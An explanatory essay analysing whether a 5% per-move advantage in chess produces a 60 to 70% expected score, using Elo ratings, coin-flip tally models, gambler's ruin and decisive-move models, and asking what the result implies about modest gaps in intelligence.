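# How small advantages per chess move become large chances of winning, and what that shows about modest gaps in intelligence

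## What is the claim, and what does one need to know about chess to judge it?

Chess is a board game in which two players take turns to move until one wins or the game is drawn. A game runs to dozens of moves, so a slightly better player has dozens of chances to choose a better move than the opponent. The claim is that a player who finds a better move only 5% of the time, and is never worse on the other 95%, wins 60 to 70% of games. People use it to argue that a modest gap in intelligence can have large effects. If being better on one move in twenty decides that many games, then perhaps thinking slightly better also makes a large difference outside chess.

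The claim has no known author or fixed wording, and it is easy to confuse with two others. Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, which disputes the idea that computational limits will keep AI weak, says that in chess "a slight advantage in picking each move" leads to almost certain victory. That is vaguer than the 5% claim, since the essay puts no number on "slight". It is also stronger, since almost certain victory means a much higher chance than 65%. The other comes from *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a 2025 story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI. A character in it compares the moves that two players would probably make across all chess positions, and about 90% of the differences favour the stronger player. Under the 5% claim, by contrast, the two players are level in nineteen positions out of twenty.

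### Two moves in forty

Chess players count a turn by each side as one move, so in a 40-move game each player makes 40 choices, and a 5% difference in the moves affects only two of them. The claimed difference in results is several times larger than the 5% one might expect from this, which would be about 52 or 53 wins in 100 instead of 50.

The claim is surprising partly because it says how often a move is better but not how much better. Two moves that each slightly improve the position are worth much less than two moves that each save a queen, but both cases fit the words "a better move 5% of the time".

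The claim covers only a player who is never worse than the opponent on any move. The per-move edge is the share of moves on which one player does better than the other, minus the share on which that player does worse. A player who is better on 5% of moves and never worse has a per-move edge of 5%, but so does a player who is better on 25% and worse on 20%.

The two opponents never choose a move in the same position, because each move changes the board before the other player's turn. Playing a better move than the opponent therefore means playing a better one than the opponent would have played in the same position. Nobody sees during the game what the opponent would have played, so one has to estimate it from the opponent's other games or by giving both players the same positions.

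### No dice, no hidden cards

Plus' *practice makes perfect* describes chess in game theory terms as a finite game with no random element, in which both players have complete information and one side's gain is the other's loss. Perfect play is therefore possible in principle. Every position has a true value (a win for White, a win for Black or a draw) that two flawless players would always reach. Nobody knows this value except in simple endgames and forced sequences.

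*Quantifying human performance in chess* (Chowdhary, Iacopini and Battiston, 2022) examined more than 120 million online games and argued that chess performance reflects skill more directly than performance in most fields, because the game has no element of chance such as dice. This makes chess convenient for studying skill, though results still vary a great deal from game to game. The paper also found runs of wins, and still longer runs of losses, beyond what randomly reshuffling each player's results would produce. It offered confidence and loss of focus only as guesses at the causes. Players overlook things and have bad days. When both players are equally likely to slip, their slips add variation that favours neither of them, and this noise makes a small advantage harder to see.

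### How engines score positions and moves

People usually judge chess moves with an engine, a chess-playing program, because even on ordinary hardware engines now play far better than any person. An engine searches millions of possible continuations and gives each position a score in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A score of +100 for White means White's advantage is worth roughly one extra pawn. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), the score reflects the pieces on the board, how active they are, the safety of the kings and the arrangement of the pawns, among other things. The score is not a probability, but many engines use a roughly S-shaped (logistic) curve to convert it into a forecast called an expected score.

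Scores for positions can also be used to score moves. *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* (Zhou, Fu and Yang, 2026) defines centipawn loss as the engine's evaluation after its own best move minus its evaluation after the player's move. If the best move leads to a position worth +40 and the player's move to one worth +10, the loss is 30 centipawns. A move that matches the engine's choice has a loss of zero.

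Centipawn loss is a handy but slightly misleading measure. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), which tests how well language models comment on chess, explains that losing 100 centipawns in a level position can turn a draw into a loss, while losing the same amount in an overwhelmingly won position doesn't change the likely result. The paper therefore grades moves by how far they lower the player's percentage chance of winning. A drop of up to 10 percentage points still counts as good play, a drop of between 10 and 20 is an "inaccuracy", and anything larger is a mistake or a blunder.

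By the same reasoning, a "better" move in the claim should mean one that leaves the player with a higher expected score than the move the other player would have chosen in that position. A move that gives away a pawn in a game already won is little or no worse in this sense than one that keeps it.

Engines do not settle every case. apriiori's *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality* (2025), a story written in reply to Yudkowsky, points out that engines agree fully on forced checkmates and solved endgames, but elsewhere they often differ slightly and occasionally a lot. An engine's evaluation may also change when it has more time to search. apriiori's characters allow that this probably matters little when one player is clearly stronger. It matters more for a claim about 5% of moves, because two sensible moves seldom get exactly the same score. To call two players "equal" on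 95% of moves, one must first decide how small a difference to ignore, and the 5% figure depends on that choice.

### Winning 65% and scoring 65%

The other half of the claim, "wins 60 to 70% of games", is also ambiguous, because chess has draws. The figure could be a win rate, which is the share of games won, or an expected score. In tournaments a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, so a player's expected score is the chance of winning plus half the chance of drawing. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026) uses this definition. A player who wins 35% of games, draws 60% and loses 5% has an expected score of 35 + 30 = 65%, in the middle of the claimed range, but a win rate of only 35%.

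Other writers leave out drawn games. These ways of counting can give very different results for the same record. *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines* (2016) uses a database in which grandmaster-level players with the white pieces won about 55,000 games, drew 50,000 and lost 15,000.

| Record | Win rate | Score (wins plus half of draws) | Wins with draws left out |
|---|---|---|---|
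| 65% wins, no draws, 35% losses | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 35% wins, 60% draws, 5% losses | 35% | 65% | 88% |
| 55,000 wins, 50,000 draws, 15,000 losses | 46% | 67% | 79% |

How much this matters depends on who is playing. Ben-Moshe and Genesove studied 3.9 million tournament games at slow time controls and found that about 24% ended in draws before 2020 and about 28% from late 2021 on. Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, found that equally matched players of expert strength and above draw between 35% and 55% of their games, and that the share rises as the players get stronger. If half of all games end in draws, no player can win 60% of them. Among strong players, then, the claim can be true only if "wins" means "scores", which is also the reading that connects it to chess ratings.

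### The claim in rating points

An Elo rating is a number fitted to a player's past results. Arpad Elo devised the system, and the World Chess Federation, FIDE, adopted it in 1970. The difference *d* between two players' ratings predicts the expected score *E* of the player who is *d* points ahead:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The formula gives an expected score of 50% for players with equal ratings, 76% for a player who leads by 200 points, and 91%, or odds of ten to one, for a player who leads by 400. After each game a player's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score, and K is a constant that FIDE sets at 40 for newcomers and 10 for established players above 2400. If a player with a K of 10 has an expected score of 64%, a win adds 3.6 points and a draw subtracts 1.4. A player whose rating is too high will keep scoring less than predicted and lose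 points until the predicted and actual scores agree.

To convert the claim, one turns the formula around:

d = 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E))

An expected score of 60% means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. The base-10 logarithm of 1.5 is 0.176, and multiplying that by 400 gives a rating lead of about 70 points. For 70%, the odds are 2.33, the logarithm is 0.368 and the lead is about 147 points. For 65%, the midpoint, the lead is about 108 points. In Yudkowsky's story, a small-town player puts his chances against a visiting International Master at "forty-sixty", and a young woman tells him he would need a rating of 2330 to have those odds against a player rated 2400, which is the same 70-point gap.

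Leads of 70 and 147 points are modest. *Four Data Science Curveballs* gives ratings of about 600 for an adult beginner, 1400 for a club player, 2200 for a master, 2800 for the human champions, and 3200 or more for computers. A lead of 147 points is about a fifteenth of the way from beginner to champion, and 70 points is about half of that. Two members of the same chess club could easily be that far apart and still enjoy playing each other. In Ben-Moshe and Genesove's recent games, the middle half of the players' ratings runs from 1733 to 2151, a spread of more than 400 points. Berg calculated that playing White, and so moving first, is worth about 35 points, so the claimed effect of two better moves per game is two to four times the effect of having White.

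The formula is accurate enough for this use. Berg checked it against about 2.1 million games between players rated at least 2000. The largest systematic error, about four percentage points of score, came from ignoring the advantage of playing White. He also found that weaker players do somewhat better against much stronger ones than the formula predicts, but the effect is slight at gaps of 70 to 147 points. Upsets can happen at any rating gap. *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines* lists a win by a player rated 1551 over one rated 2573, when the formula gives the weaker player roughly a one in 360 chance.

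The formula does not separate wins from draws, and forgetting this makes the claim easy to misjudge. *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines* reports that a player with a 100-point lead wins 70% of games, not counting draws, while the formula gives a score of 64% for the same lead. Both figures can be right. If 30% of games are draws, the stronger player wins 49% and loses 21%, which is a score of 64% and also 70% of the games that weren't drawn.

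Taken literally, as a win rate, the claim requires a much bigger gap. Berg fitted an equation for the chance of a draw. Together with the Elo formula, it implies that a player rated 2500 needs a lead of about 195 points to win 60% of games outright, and about 265 to win 70%. So depending on what "wins" means, the claim could describe a lead as small as 70 points or as large as 265.

Ratings are also purely relative. The formula gives the same prediction for 2400 against 2200 as for 1800 against 1600, and if everybody improved equally, no rating would change. Ben-Moshe and Genesove think that something close to this happened after 2020, when much stronger engines became freely available. Draws became more frequent, as they are among better players, while the spread of ratings hardly changed. Elo's formula therefore links a lead of 108 points to how often one player gets the better of another,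 but not to how many better moves that takes.

The claim is that this connection holds, and it raises three questions. The first is whether a per-move edge of 5% produces an expected score of 60 to 70%, and what one has to assume about the value of a better move to get that result. The second is whether real chess works that way, when each player is sometimes better and sometimes worse than the other, and both are often wrong. If the figure does hold for real chess, the third question is whether it implies anything about intelligence, since most of what people use intelligence for is not a contest of forty alternating turns with a single result at the end.

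## How does a 5% edge per move become a 60 to 70% chance of winning?

Nobody seems to have published a calculation behind the 5% claim. *Complexity no Bar to AI* derives match results from ratings, but not game results from single moves. One has to reconstruct the arithmetic, and two quite different simplified games both produce the claimed figure. In one, the player who wins more turns wins the game, and two better moves tip the count. In the other, most better moves change nothing, but an occasional one decides the game. The two games give similar results for the exact case in the claim, but very different ones once the weaker player also finds some better moves.

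### Forty flips of a slightly loaded coin

In the tally model, one player or the other wins each turn, and whoever wins more turns wins the game. A 40-move game has 40 turns. The stronger player wins 5% of the turns by finding a better move. On the other 95%, the players are equally good and a coin flip decides, which gives each player 47.5% of all turns. So the stronger player wins each turn with probability 0.05 + 0.475 = 0.525, and the weaker player with probability 0.475.

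Robertie (2013) argues in *Luck in Chess* that chess is as probabilistic as backgammon, and that people miss this because they see no source of randomness. His example is Garry Kasparov, rated 2800, against a grandmaster rated 2600. Kasparov is clearly the better player and reliably wins about three out of four decisive games, but he loses the rest. The coin flips stand for whatever causes those losses.

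Over a single turn, the stronger player wins 52.5% of the time. To finish ahead over three turns, that player must win at least two. The chance of winning all three is 0.525³, or 14.5%, and the chance of winning exactly two is 3 × 0.525² × 0.475, or 39.3%, for a total of 53.7%. The same calculation for 40 turns, with more terms to add, puts the stronger player ahead in 56.4% of games, level at 20 turns each in 11.9%, and behind in 31.7%. If a level count is a draw worth half a point, the expected score is 62.3%.

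There is a shortcut that also shows where the figure comes from. Add one to the stronger player's lead for each turn won and subtract one for each turn lost. The lead grows by 0.525 − 0.475 = 0.05 per turn on average, so after N turns it averages 0.05N. Around that average it varies a good deal. Each turn has a variance of almost exactly 1, the variances of independent turns add up, and the standard deviation, which measures the typical size of the variation, is therefore about √N. Over many turns the final lead roughly follows a bell curve, and the expected score is

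P ≈ Φ(0.05N / √N) = Φ(0.05√N)

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above the middle. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(2) is about 98%. With 40 turns, 0.05√N is 0.316, so the expected score is Φ(0.316), or 62%, which is very close to the exact sum. The expected score rises to 67% with 80 turns and 69% with 100.

Solving the formula for the number of turns gives about 26 turns for 60% and about 110 for 70%. Most serious chess games last between 26 and 110 turns, so this is a plausible origin for "60 to 70%", though it remains a guess. The tally model supports the claim only if "wins" refers to expected score, because the chance of finishing strictly ahead after 40 turns is only 56%.

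Two copies of the weaker player would be evenly matched. In a 40-move game, replacing one copy with the stronger player changes only that side's 40 choices and, at 5%, improves two of them. The stronger player would also have improved on 5% of the weaker player's 40 choices, but adding those to get 80 comparisons counts the same advantage twice. The 67% figure applies to a game with 80 moves per side.

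### Why the advantage grows with the square root

After 40 turns the average lead is 2, while the typical random variation is about 6, so the coin flips usually matter more than the better moves. After 400 turns the average lead and the variation are both 20, and the stronger player is ahead 84% of the time. After 4,000 turns the average lead is 200 and the variation is 63, which makes an upset nearly impossible. The average lead grows in proportion to the number of turns because every turn adds the same small amount, while the variation grows more slowly because lucky and unlucky flips partly cancel.

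The chance of winning depends on the ratio of the two, which grows with √N. Doubling that ratio takes either a contest four times as long or twice the edge per move.

An even simpler rule works for small edges. The bell curve has a height of about 0.4 near its middle, so the gain over 50% is roughly 0.4 × edge × √N. In a 40-turn game, each percentage point of edge adds about 2.5 percentage points of expected score. A 5% edge therefore adds about 12 points over forty turns, compared with 2.5 over a single turn.

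| Per-move edge | 20 turns | 40 turns | 80 turns | 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 52% | 53% | 54% | 54% |
| 5% | 59% | 62% | 67% | 69% |
| 10% | 67% | 74% | 81% | 84% |
| 20% | 81% | 90% | 96% | 98% |

The result depends much more on the edge than on the length of the game. A 1% edge over 40 turns gives an expected score of 52.5%, which two players could hardly notice without playing hundreds of games. If the true edge were 10%, the expected score over the same 40 turns would be 74%, and the claimed 60 to 70% would be too low. Anyone who uses the claim therefore needs to know whether the 5% was measured or is just a round number.

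*Complexity no Bar to AI* makes a stronger claim, that a slight advantage in picking each move leads to almost certain victory. If "slight" means 5% and "almost certain" means 99%, the tally model requires about 2,200 turns, the length of 55 ordinary games. Reaching 99% within a single 40-turn game would take a per-move edge of about 35%, which is not slight. As evidence, the essay cites how much the Go program AlphaGo's ranking changed when its neural network became a little better at predicting the next move. But a small improvement in predicting moves is not necessarily a small per-move edge as defined here, and a Go game has many more turns than a chess game.

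In *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, victory is almost certain, but the advantage on each move is much larger. If the stronger player won nine out of ten turns, the edge would be 80%, and the weaker player would practically never win a 40-turn game.

### Stopping when one side is far enough ahead

Real chess games usually end when one player is so far behind that the position is lost, rather than after a fixed number of moves. In a variant of the tally model that reflects this, the first player to get *k* turns ahead wins.

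This is an old problem in probability, called gambler's ruin, in which two players with equal stakes bet one coin at a time until one of them has nothing left. Evans, Peköz and Righter (2023), in *Increasing Gambler's Ruin duration and Brownian Motion exit times*, report that Pascal and Fermat worked out each player's chances, and that the problem appeared in the earliest published book on probability, by Huygens in 1657. If *p* is the stronger player's chance of winning a turn, that player's chance of getting *k* ahead first is

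P = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

For every sequence of turns that ends with the stronger player *k* ahead, swapping that player's wins and losses gives a sequence that ends with the weaker player *k* ahead. The first sequence has *k* extra wins where the second has *k* extra losses. The remaining turns in each are split evenly between wins and losses, so they contribute equally to the probability of both sequences. The first is therefore (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely as the second. This holds for every such pair, so the odds of winning the whole game are the odds of winning one turn, raised to the power *k*.

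With a 5% edge the formula becomes

P = 1 / (1 + (0.475 / 0.525)^k)

The stronger player wins 60% of games when the required lead is 4 and 69% when it is 8. The stronger player's lead grows by an average of 0.05 per turn, so the average length of a game is the average final lead divided by 0.05. For *k* = 6, the game ends with a lead of +6 about 64.6% of the time and −6 the rest, so the average final lead is 1.75 and the average game lasts 35 turns.

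| Required lead | Chance of winning | Average length | Same odds in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 4 turns | 35 |
| 4 | 60% | 16 turns | 70 |
| 6 | 65% | 35 turns | 104 |
| 8 | 69% | 61 turns | 139 |
| 12 | 77% | 129 turns | 209 |
| 20 | 88% | 305 turns | 348 |

So if we set the required lead to make games about as long as real chess games, the chance of winning falls in the middle of the claimed 60 to 70% range. This is mildly reassuring, since the number of turns is now a result rather than an assumption, as it was in the fixed-length version.

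Evans and colleagues prove that in this kind of contest, the length of a game is independent of who wins. The stronger player is as likely to have won a game that ended after 15 turns as one that ended after 150, so the weaker player's wins are no quicker on average than the stronger player's. A larger required lead helps the stronger player, and it also makes games longer because larger leads take longer to build. Evans and colleagues also show that games become longer as the players become more equal.

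The last column of the table works because the formula has the same logistic shape as Elo's. Each extra turn of lead needed to win multiplies the stronger player's odds by about 1.105, which adds about 17 rating points. The rating gap therefore behaves like the edge on one turn multiplied by the lead the game requires.

The University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024), a set of course notes on chess data, reaches Elo's curve from a similar starting point. The notes describe an "incremental struggle", using the example of a cricket bowler and a batter. If both do well, or both do badly, the contest continues. It ends when one does well and the other does badly. Each player's chance of winning depends only on the difference between two numbers, one for each player, and follows Elo's formula.

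Zhou and colleagues use the same mathematics to update players' ratings. Their system keeps a running total that rises when a player's moves are better than expected from the player's rating and falls when they are worse. When the total reaches an upper or lower boundary, the system adjusts the rating. Neuroscientists developed this "drift-diffusion" model to describe how people decide between two options on noisy evidence. Because reaching a boundary changes a rating and does not end the game, the system does not test whether chess games are won this way. It does show that treating moves as small, noisy steps towards a threshold is a natural way to model chess.

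### One move that settles the game

Many chess players would object that a game isn't decided by tallying who made the better move each turn. A player can make 39 slightly better moves and still lose by leaving the queen where the opponent can take it. According to *Playing Strength*, a reference page for chess programmers, Tord Romstad holds that practical strength depends mainly on a player's worst moves, more than on the best or average ones. If he is right, most of the turns in a tally don't affect the result.

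The decisive-move model takes this view to its extreme. Each better move has a fixed chance *c* of immediately deciding the game in the stronger player's favour, and otherwise has no effect. If no better move decides the game, the players have equal chances.

At 5% per move, a 40-move game contains two better moves on average, but the number varies. There are none in 13% of games, one in 27%, two in 28%, and three or more in 32%. At least one better move therefore occurs in 87% of games (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). If any better move were enough to win, the stronger player would win all of those games and half of the rest, for an expected score of 94%.

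That is far above the claim, so most better moves must fail to decide anything. The chance that a given turn settles the game is 0.05 × *c*, and the chance that all 40 turns leave it open is (1 − 0.05c)⁴⁰. The stronger player scores half in the open games and wins the others:

P = 1 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.05c)⁴⁰

To get a score of 60%, *c* has to be about 11%, rising to 18% for a score of 65% and about 25% for 70%. In this model, the 60 to 70% claim holds only if between one in nine and one in four better moves turn an even game into a win. If *c* were 1%, because most better moves are only slightly better, the score would be just 51%. If *c* were 50%, the score would be 82%.

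Unlike the tally model, this one cannot produce a figure from the 5% alone. It also needs *c*, which depends on how good the better moves are. In *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026), one well-chosen engine move per game raised White's average score from 0.51 to 0.67. That corresponds to a *c* of about a third for moves picked because they mattered.

An advantage also builds up faster over a long game in the decisive-move model than in the tally model. Nothing can undo a decisive move, and each turn is another chance to make one, whereas in a tally luck keeps accumulating alongside the edge. If *c* is 18%, so that the expected score is 65% after 40 turns, it reaches 99% after about 440 turns, a fifth of the number the tally model requires. *Complexity no Bar to AI* describes a similar situation, in which each action in a long sequence carries a small chance of a blunder. A player who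 blunders on 1% of moves has a 67% chance of getting through 40 moves without a blunder, compared with 45% for a player who blunders on 2%.

### What does "never worse" contribute?

In the tally model, the expected score after 40 turns depends only on the per-move edge, so the stronger player doesn't have to be "never worse". Suppose that player is better on 30% of turns and worse on 25%, and coin flips decide the remaining 45%. The edge is still 5%, so the player still wins 30 + 22.5 = 52.5% of turns and has an expected score of 62%.

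The coin flips seem to conflict with the claim that the stronger player is never worse, since the weaker player wins 47.5% of the turns. The claim can still hold if it means that the weaker player is never *more likely* to find the better move, whatever the position, though either player may slip on a given turn. The flips then represent noise. This is probably what people have in mind, because nobody believes that two human players of similar strength play identical moves for 38 turns out of 40.

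Taken literally, however, "never worse" means that neither player gains anything on the other 95% of turns. The weaker player never gets ahead, so a single better move is enough for the stronger player to win. At least one such move occurs in 87% of games, which makes the stronger player's expected score 94% rather than 62%. The coin flips account for the entire difference.

Chess programmers meet the same contrast when they test engines against each other. *Calculating the LOS (likelihood of superiority) from results*, a forum discussion, gives a formula that estimates how likely it is that the engine with the better result is really the stronger one. The formula is the tally formula run backwards, Φ((wins − losses) / √(wins + losses)), and it ignores draws. If an engine wins 21 games and loses 19, the formula gives a 62% chance that it is stronger. If it wins two games, loses none and draws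 38, it is still two ahead, but the formula gives 92%. The second figure is rough because there are so few decisive games, but it is higher because wins and losses add noise and draws don't.

The tally model assumes that a turn won by luck shifts the lead as much as a turn won by a better move. If each lucky turn shifted the lead only half as much as a better move, the expected score after 40 turns would be about 72%. If it shifted the lead twice as much, the expected score would be 56%. The 62% therefore depends as much on this assumption about luck, which is missing from the claim, as on the 5% edge.

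The result of the decisive-move model depends heavily on the assumption that the stronger player is never worse. Suppose the stronger player is instead better on 30% of turns and worse on 25%, which is still a 5% edge per move. If *c* stays at 18%, the value that gives 65%, and each better move by either side has the same chance of deciding the game, the expected score falls to about 54%. Almost every game is now decided, usually early on, and the stronger player makes the deciding move in 30 cases out of 55. The score falls because the weaker player now also gets decisive chances, and nearly as many.

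The formula from the University at Buffalo notes shows the same thing. If one player does well on 55% of turns and the other on 50%, and the contest ends the first time one does well and the other badly, the stronger player wins 55% of the time. If they do well on 95% and 90% of turns instead, the stronger player wins 68% of the time, and at 99% and 94%, 86%. The per-move edge is 5 percentage points in all three cases, but the weaker player makes twice as many errors as the stronger one in the second case (10% against 5%) and six times as many in the third (6% against 1%). When a single error can decide the game, the ratio between the players' error rates matters more than the difference.

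A 5% edge per move does not by itself determine the chance of winning. In a game where many small gains add up, the difference between the players is nearly all we need to know. In a game decided by rare blunders, we also need to know how often the weaker player makes the better move, and the claim, taken literally, assumes this never happens. If real players each make the better move some of the time, the claim holds unchanged under the tally model but mostly fails under the decisive-move model.

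### From one game to a match

An advantage grows over the games of a match, as it does over the turns of a game. To win a best-of-five match, a player must win three games before losing three. A player who wins 60% of games, with no draws, has a 21.6% chance (0.6³) of doing this in exactly three games, 25.9% in four and 20.7% in five, for a total of 68%. By the same calculation, a player who wins 65% of games has a 76% chance of winning the match, and one who wins 70% has an 84% chance.

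A match is a slightly less reliable test than a single tally of the same turns, because it ignores the margin of each win: a game won by one turn counts the same as a game won by ten. Five games of 40 turns contain 200 turns. If all 200 were counted in a single tally, a 5% edge would give the stronger player an expected score of 76%, compared with 72% in a best-of-five match. To have a 99% chance of winning the match, the stronger player would need a best of about 83 games, or more than 3,300 turns, compared with 2,200 turns in a single tally.

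*Complexity no Bar to AI* uses a match between Magnus Carlsen and the chess engine Komodo to show how advantages grow. Carlsen's peak rating was about 2882, and the essay gives 3358 for Komodo, probably the highest-rated engine in 2016. The 476-point difference gives Komodo an expected score of 94%. From this the essay concludes that Komodo would win about 94% of its games and about 99.8% of five-game matches, losing one match in 500. The match figure is correct if Komodo wins 94% of games, because it would then win 83.1% of matches in three games, 15.0% in four and 1.8% in five, and the unrounded figures add up to 99.8%.

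The mistake is treating an expected score as a win rate. Komodo could score 94% by winning 94 games in 100 and losing six, but also by winning 88 and drawing 12. In the second case, it would win fewer than the essay's "94% of its games" but would be more likely to win a five-game match than the essay calculates. It would fail to win the match only by drawing all five games, which would happen about once in 40,000 matches.

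Draws have a similar effect on smaller advantages. A player who wins 40% of games, draws 40% and loses 20% has an expected score of 60%. Over five games, that player finishes ahead 62% of the time, level 19% and behind 19%, for an expected match score of 72%, compared with 68% without draws. Draws reduce the effect of luck, so the same expected score per game leads to a higher expected score over the match.

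The Komodo example therefore holds up, but it does not show what a *slight* advantage does. In the tally model, a 94% chance of winning a 40-turn game requires a per-move edge of about 24%, nearly five times the edge in the claim. A match makes a large advantage overwhelming, but a player with a 60% chance of winning each game needs a best of about 130 games to have a 99% chance of winning the match.

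Match rules can help a player as much as a small advantage in skill. ChessBase, a chess software and news company, published simulations of world championship matches between two equally strong players. Of the 24-game matches, 13.9% ended in a 12–12 tie. Because the champion traditionally kept the title after a tie, the champion retained it in 57.0% of those matches. A player would need a per-move edge of nearly 3% to have the same odds in a single 40-turn game.

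All these match figures also assume that one game has no influence on the next, but Chowdhary and colleagues found winning and losing streaks in online games, which suggests that it does. If a bad day affects several games in a row, a five-game match gives the better player fewer than five independent chances to win, and it amplifies the advantage less than the formula predicts. Turns within a game may not be independent either, because one poor move can easily lead to another.

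## What makes one chess move better than another?

Both models in the previous section assume that on some turns one player's move is simply better. But there are at least three ways to rank moves: by the result if both sides played perfectly from then on, by an engine's score, or by an estimate of how many points the move will bring against the actual opponent. The three rankings usually agree about terrible moves. They agree less about small differences, and a 5% edge may consist mostly of those.

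### Won, drawn or lost

Under perfect play, every chess position is a win for one side or a draw. The usual argument works back from the end of the game, where the rules determine the result. Checkmate is a loss for the player whose king is trapped, and stalemate is a draw. A position one move earlier is a win for the player to move if at least one move reaches a position that is lost for the opponent, a loss if every move reaches a position that is won for the opponent, and a draw otherwise. The same rule labels the positions one move before that, and so on back to the start of the game. In practice there are far too many positions to label, and computers have finished only those with seven pieces or fewer.

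Game theorists call this result Zermelo's theorem, after the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published a paper on chess in 1913. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, show that he did not work back from the end of the game. He was more interested in how quickly a player with a winning position can force the win. The clear statement that every position is won, lost or drawn came from the Hungarian mathematician László Kalmár in 1928–29.

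A move can only keep or lower the value of the mover's position, because that value is already based on the best move. Every move in a lost position is therefore equally good, and every move in a drawn position either keeps the draw or loses.

If a won position counts as 1 point, a drawn one as ½ and a lost one as 0, a player's final score is exactly the value of the starting position, minus whatever the player gives away, plus whatever the opponent gives away. Most experts believe the starting position is a draw, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, a player who scores 65% gives away 0.15 points per game less than the opponent does. If each error loses half a point, that is 0.3 fewer errors per game, or about one fewer in every 130 moves. The per-move edge compares two players in the same position, so this figure doesn't quite measure it. But the claim involves two better moves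 per game, and 0.3 is so much smaller that most of those moves probably don't change the theoretical result, so they must be better in some finer sense.

### Finer grades from an engine

An engine can't calculate most games to the end, so its scores are estimates, which differ between engines and change with search time. In apriiori's story, a character imagines a move that loses 30 centipawns according to one engine and 50 according to another. If both engines score the other player's move as losing 40, they rank the two moves differently.

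Even very strong engines misjudge moves. Ismail (2022), in *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge*, used engines to assess more than a billion moves and added up how much expected score each player's moves gave away per game. The total was negative for the best engines, including −0.29 points per game for the top version of Stockfish. A perfect assessment could not give a negative total, since no move is better than the best one. Ismail concludes that these engines were stronger than the engines assessing them.

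He also points out that an engine evaluates a position as if it were playing against itself. A score of +30 is therefore a prediction about a game between two engines, and two club players may find the same position much easier for one side.

### The best move against this opponent

The claim requires judging moves by expected score, a practical measure that can contradict their theoretical value. apriiori describes a forced win that begins with a queen sacrifice and continues through a long sequence that is easy to get wrong. If the player would get the sequence right only 30% of the time and lose otherwise, the winning move has an expected score of 30%. A quiet move that loses against perfect play may have an expected score of 60% if the opponent is unlikely to find the refutation.

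apriiori guesses that a losing move is rarely better in practice than a winning one, at least among strong players, but that it's not very uncommon for a losing move to be better than one that holds a draw. Outside simple endgames nobody can check, because nobody knows which moves are which.

### Skill as many small arrows

*The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* defends the idea that one player can simply be better than another. Its main character, Mr. Humman, is a weak player with a high opinion of himself. He argues that no single number can describe a chess player, because everyone is stronger in some parts of the game than in others, and anyone may play worse after a bad night's sleep. Tessa, the young woman he argues with, accepts these facts but rejects his conclusion.

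She imagines a list of every possible position, with the probability that a given player would make each legal move there. To compare two players, she draws an arrow for each position. The arrow points to the player whose move would probably be better, and its length shows the size of the difference. Some arrows point to the weaker player, but if 90% point to the stronger one, the total clearly favours the stronger player when positions are weighted by how likely they are to come up when these two play. Forks, skewers and lost sleep all affect the total, and together they result in Mr. Humman beating a certain clubmate 75% of the time rather than 50%.

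The picture also suggests why one rating per player predicts results so well. Suppose that in one position Ann's move is 10 centipawns better than Bob's, and Bob's is 5 better than Carl's, so Ann's is 15 better than Carl's. If the gaps add like this in every position, they also add on average, and the three players can be placed on a single scale. Elo's formula likewise assumes that rating gaps add, which means that odds multiply. If Ann beats Bob at odds of 3 to 1, and Bob beats Carl at 3 to 1, the formula predicts odds of 9 to 1 for Ann against Carl, or a 90% score.

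Adding up the advantages of individual moves works only if each move is equally good against every opponent and the same positions matter whoever is playing. Critics have disputed both assumptions.

### Objections to the arrows

One commenter on the story asked why a move could not be good against positional players, who build up slowly, and bad against tactical players, who look for immediate threats. Another replied that such a move is simply bad, and that the positional player fails to punish it. That is fair if "bad" refers to perfect play. But the arrows still don't explain ratings, because ratings depend on points scored, and a player still scores points with a bad move that goes unpunished.

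Strong players sometimes choose moves that an engine would count as errors. According to apriiori, they study the openings their next opponent prefers, and may plan a line that gives up as much as 30 centipawns if they expect the opponent to be unprepared for it. In blitz, where each player has only a few minutes, some give up half a pawn or more to reach a complicated position that they expect to handle better than their opponent under time pressure.

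Ismail's figures may show the same thing at the highest level. By the engine's evaluation, Bobby Fischer gave away 0.75 points per game in elite games, and Magnus Carlsen gave away 0.66. Yet the two tied for the top score on a measure that combines engine evaluations with game results. Ismail suggests that Fischer's moves led his opponents to make more errors. Weaker opponents could also explain the tie, since Ismail did not adjust the grandmasters' scores for their opponents' ratings.

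The other assumption, that the same positions matter in every pairing, fails because players choose which positions to play toward. Mr. Humman specializes in an opening called the Ethiopian. apriiori's version of Tessa realizes that it doesn't matter whether his rival Mr. Neumann could play it as well as he does. Mr. Neumann only has to play well against it, and can use a different opening himself. The natural way to measure a per-move edge, comparing both players' moves in the same position, therefore includes some positions that one of them would never enter.

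A player can gain an edge just by steering the game into positions that suit her. Suppose Ann does better than Bob on a net 10% of moves in open positions and worse on a net 10% in closed ones. They are level over an even mix of positions. If Ann can get three quarters of the moves played in open positions, her edge is 7.5% − 2.5% = 5%, the whole of the claimed advantage. A test that gave both players the same random positions would not detect this edge.

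### Two programs that never lose

A commenter on the story made an extreme version of the objection, using two imaginary programs, Bot A and Bot B. Both evaluate every position correctly and never make a move that lowers its true value. If chess is a draw from the starting position, neither can lose.

Bot A and Bot B differ in how they choose among moves of equal theoretical value. Bot A picks the moves that a program built to beat humans would pick, so it keeps setting its opponent problems and would beat practically every human. Bot B offers a draw in any drawn position. If the opponent declines, it heads for positions that give the opponent as few chances as possible to go wrong, so it would draw with those same people.

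The programs are equal in every position by the standard of perfect play, and they would draw with each other. A player who scores 50% against everyone gets the average rating of their opponents, so Bot B would be rated about 1000 among beginners and 2700 among top grandmasters. No real player is like this, but the example shows that avoiding theoretical errors and winning games are separate skills.

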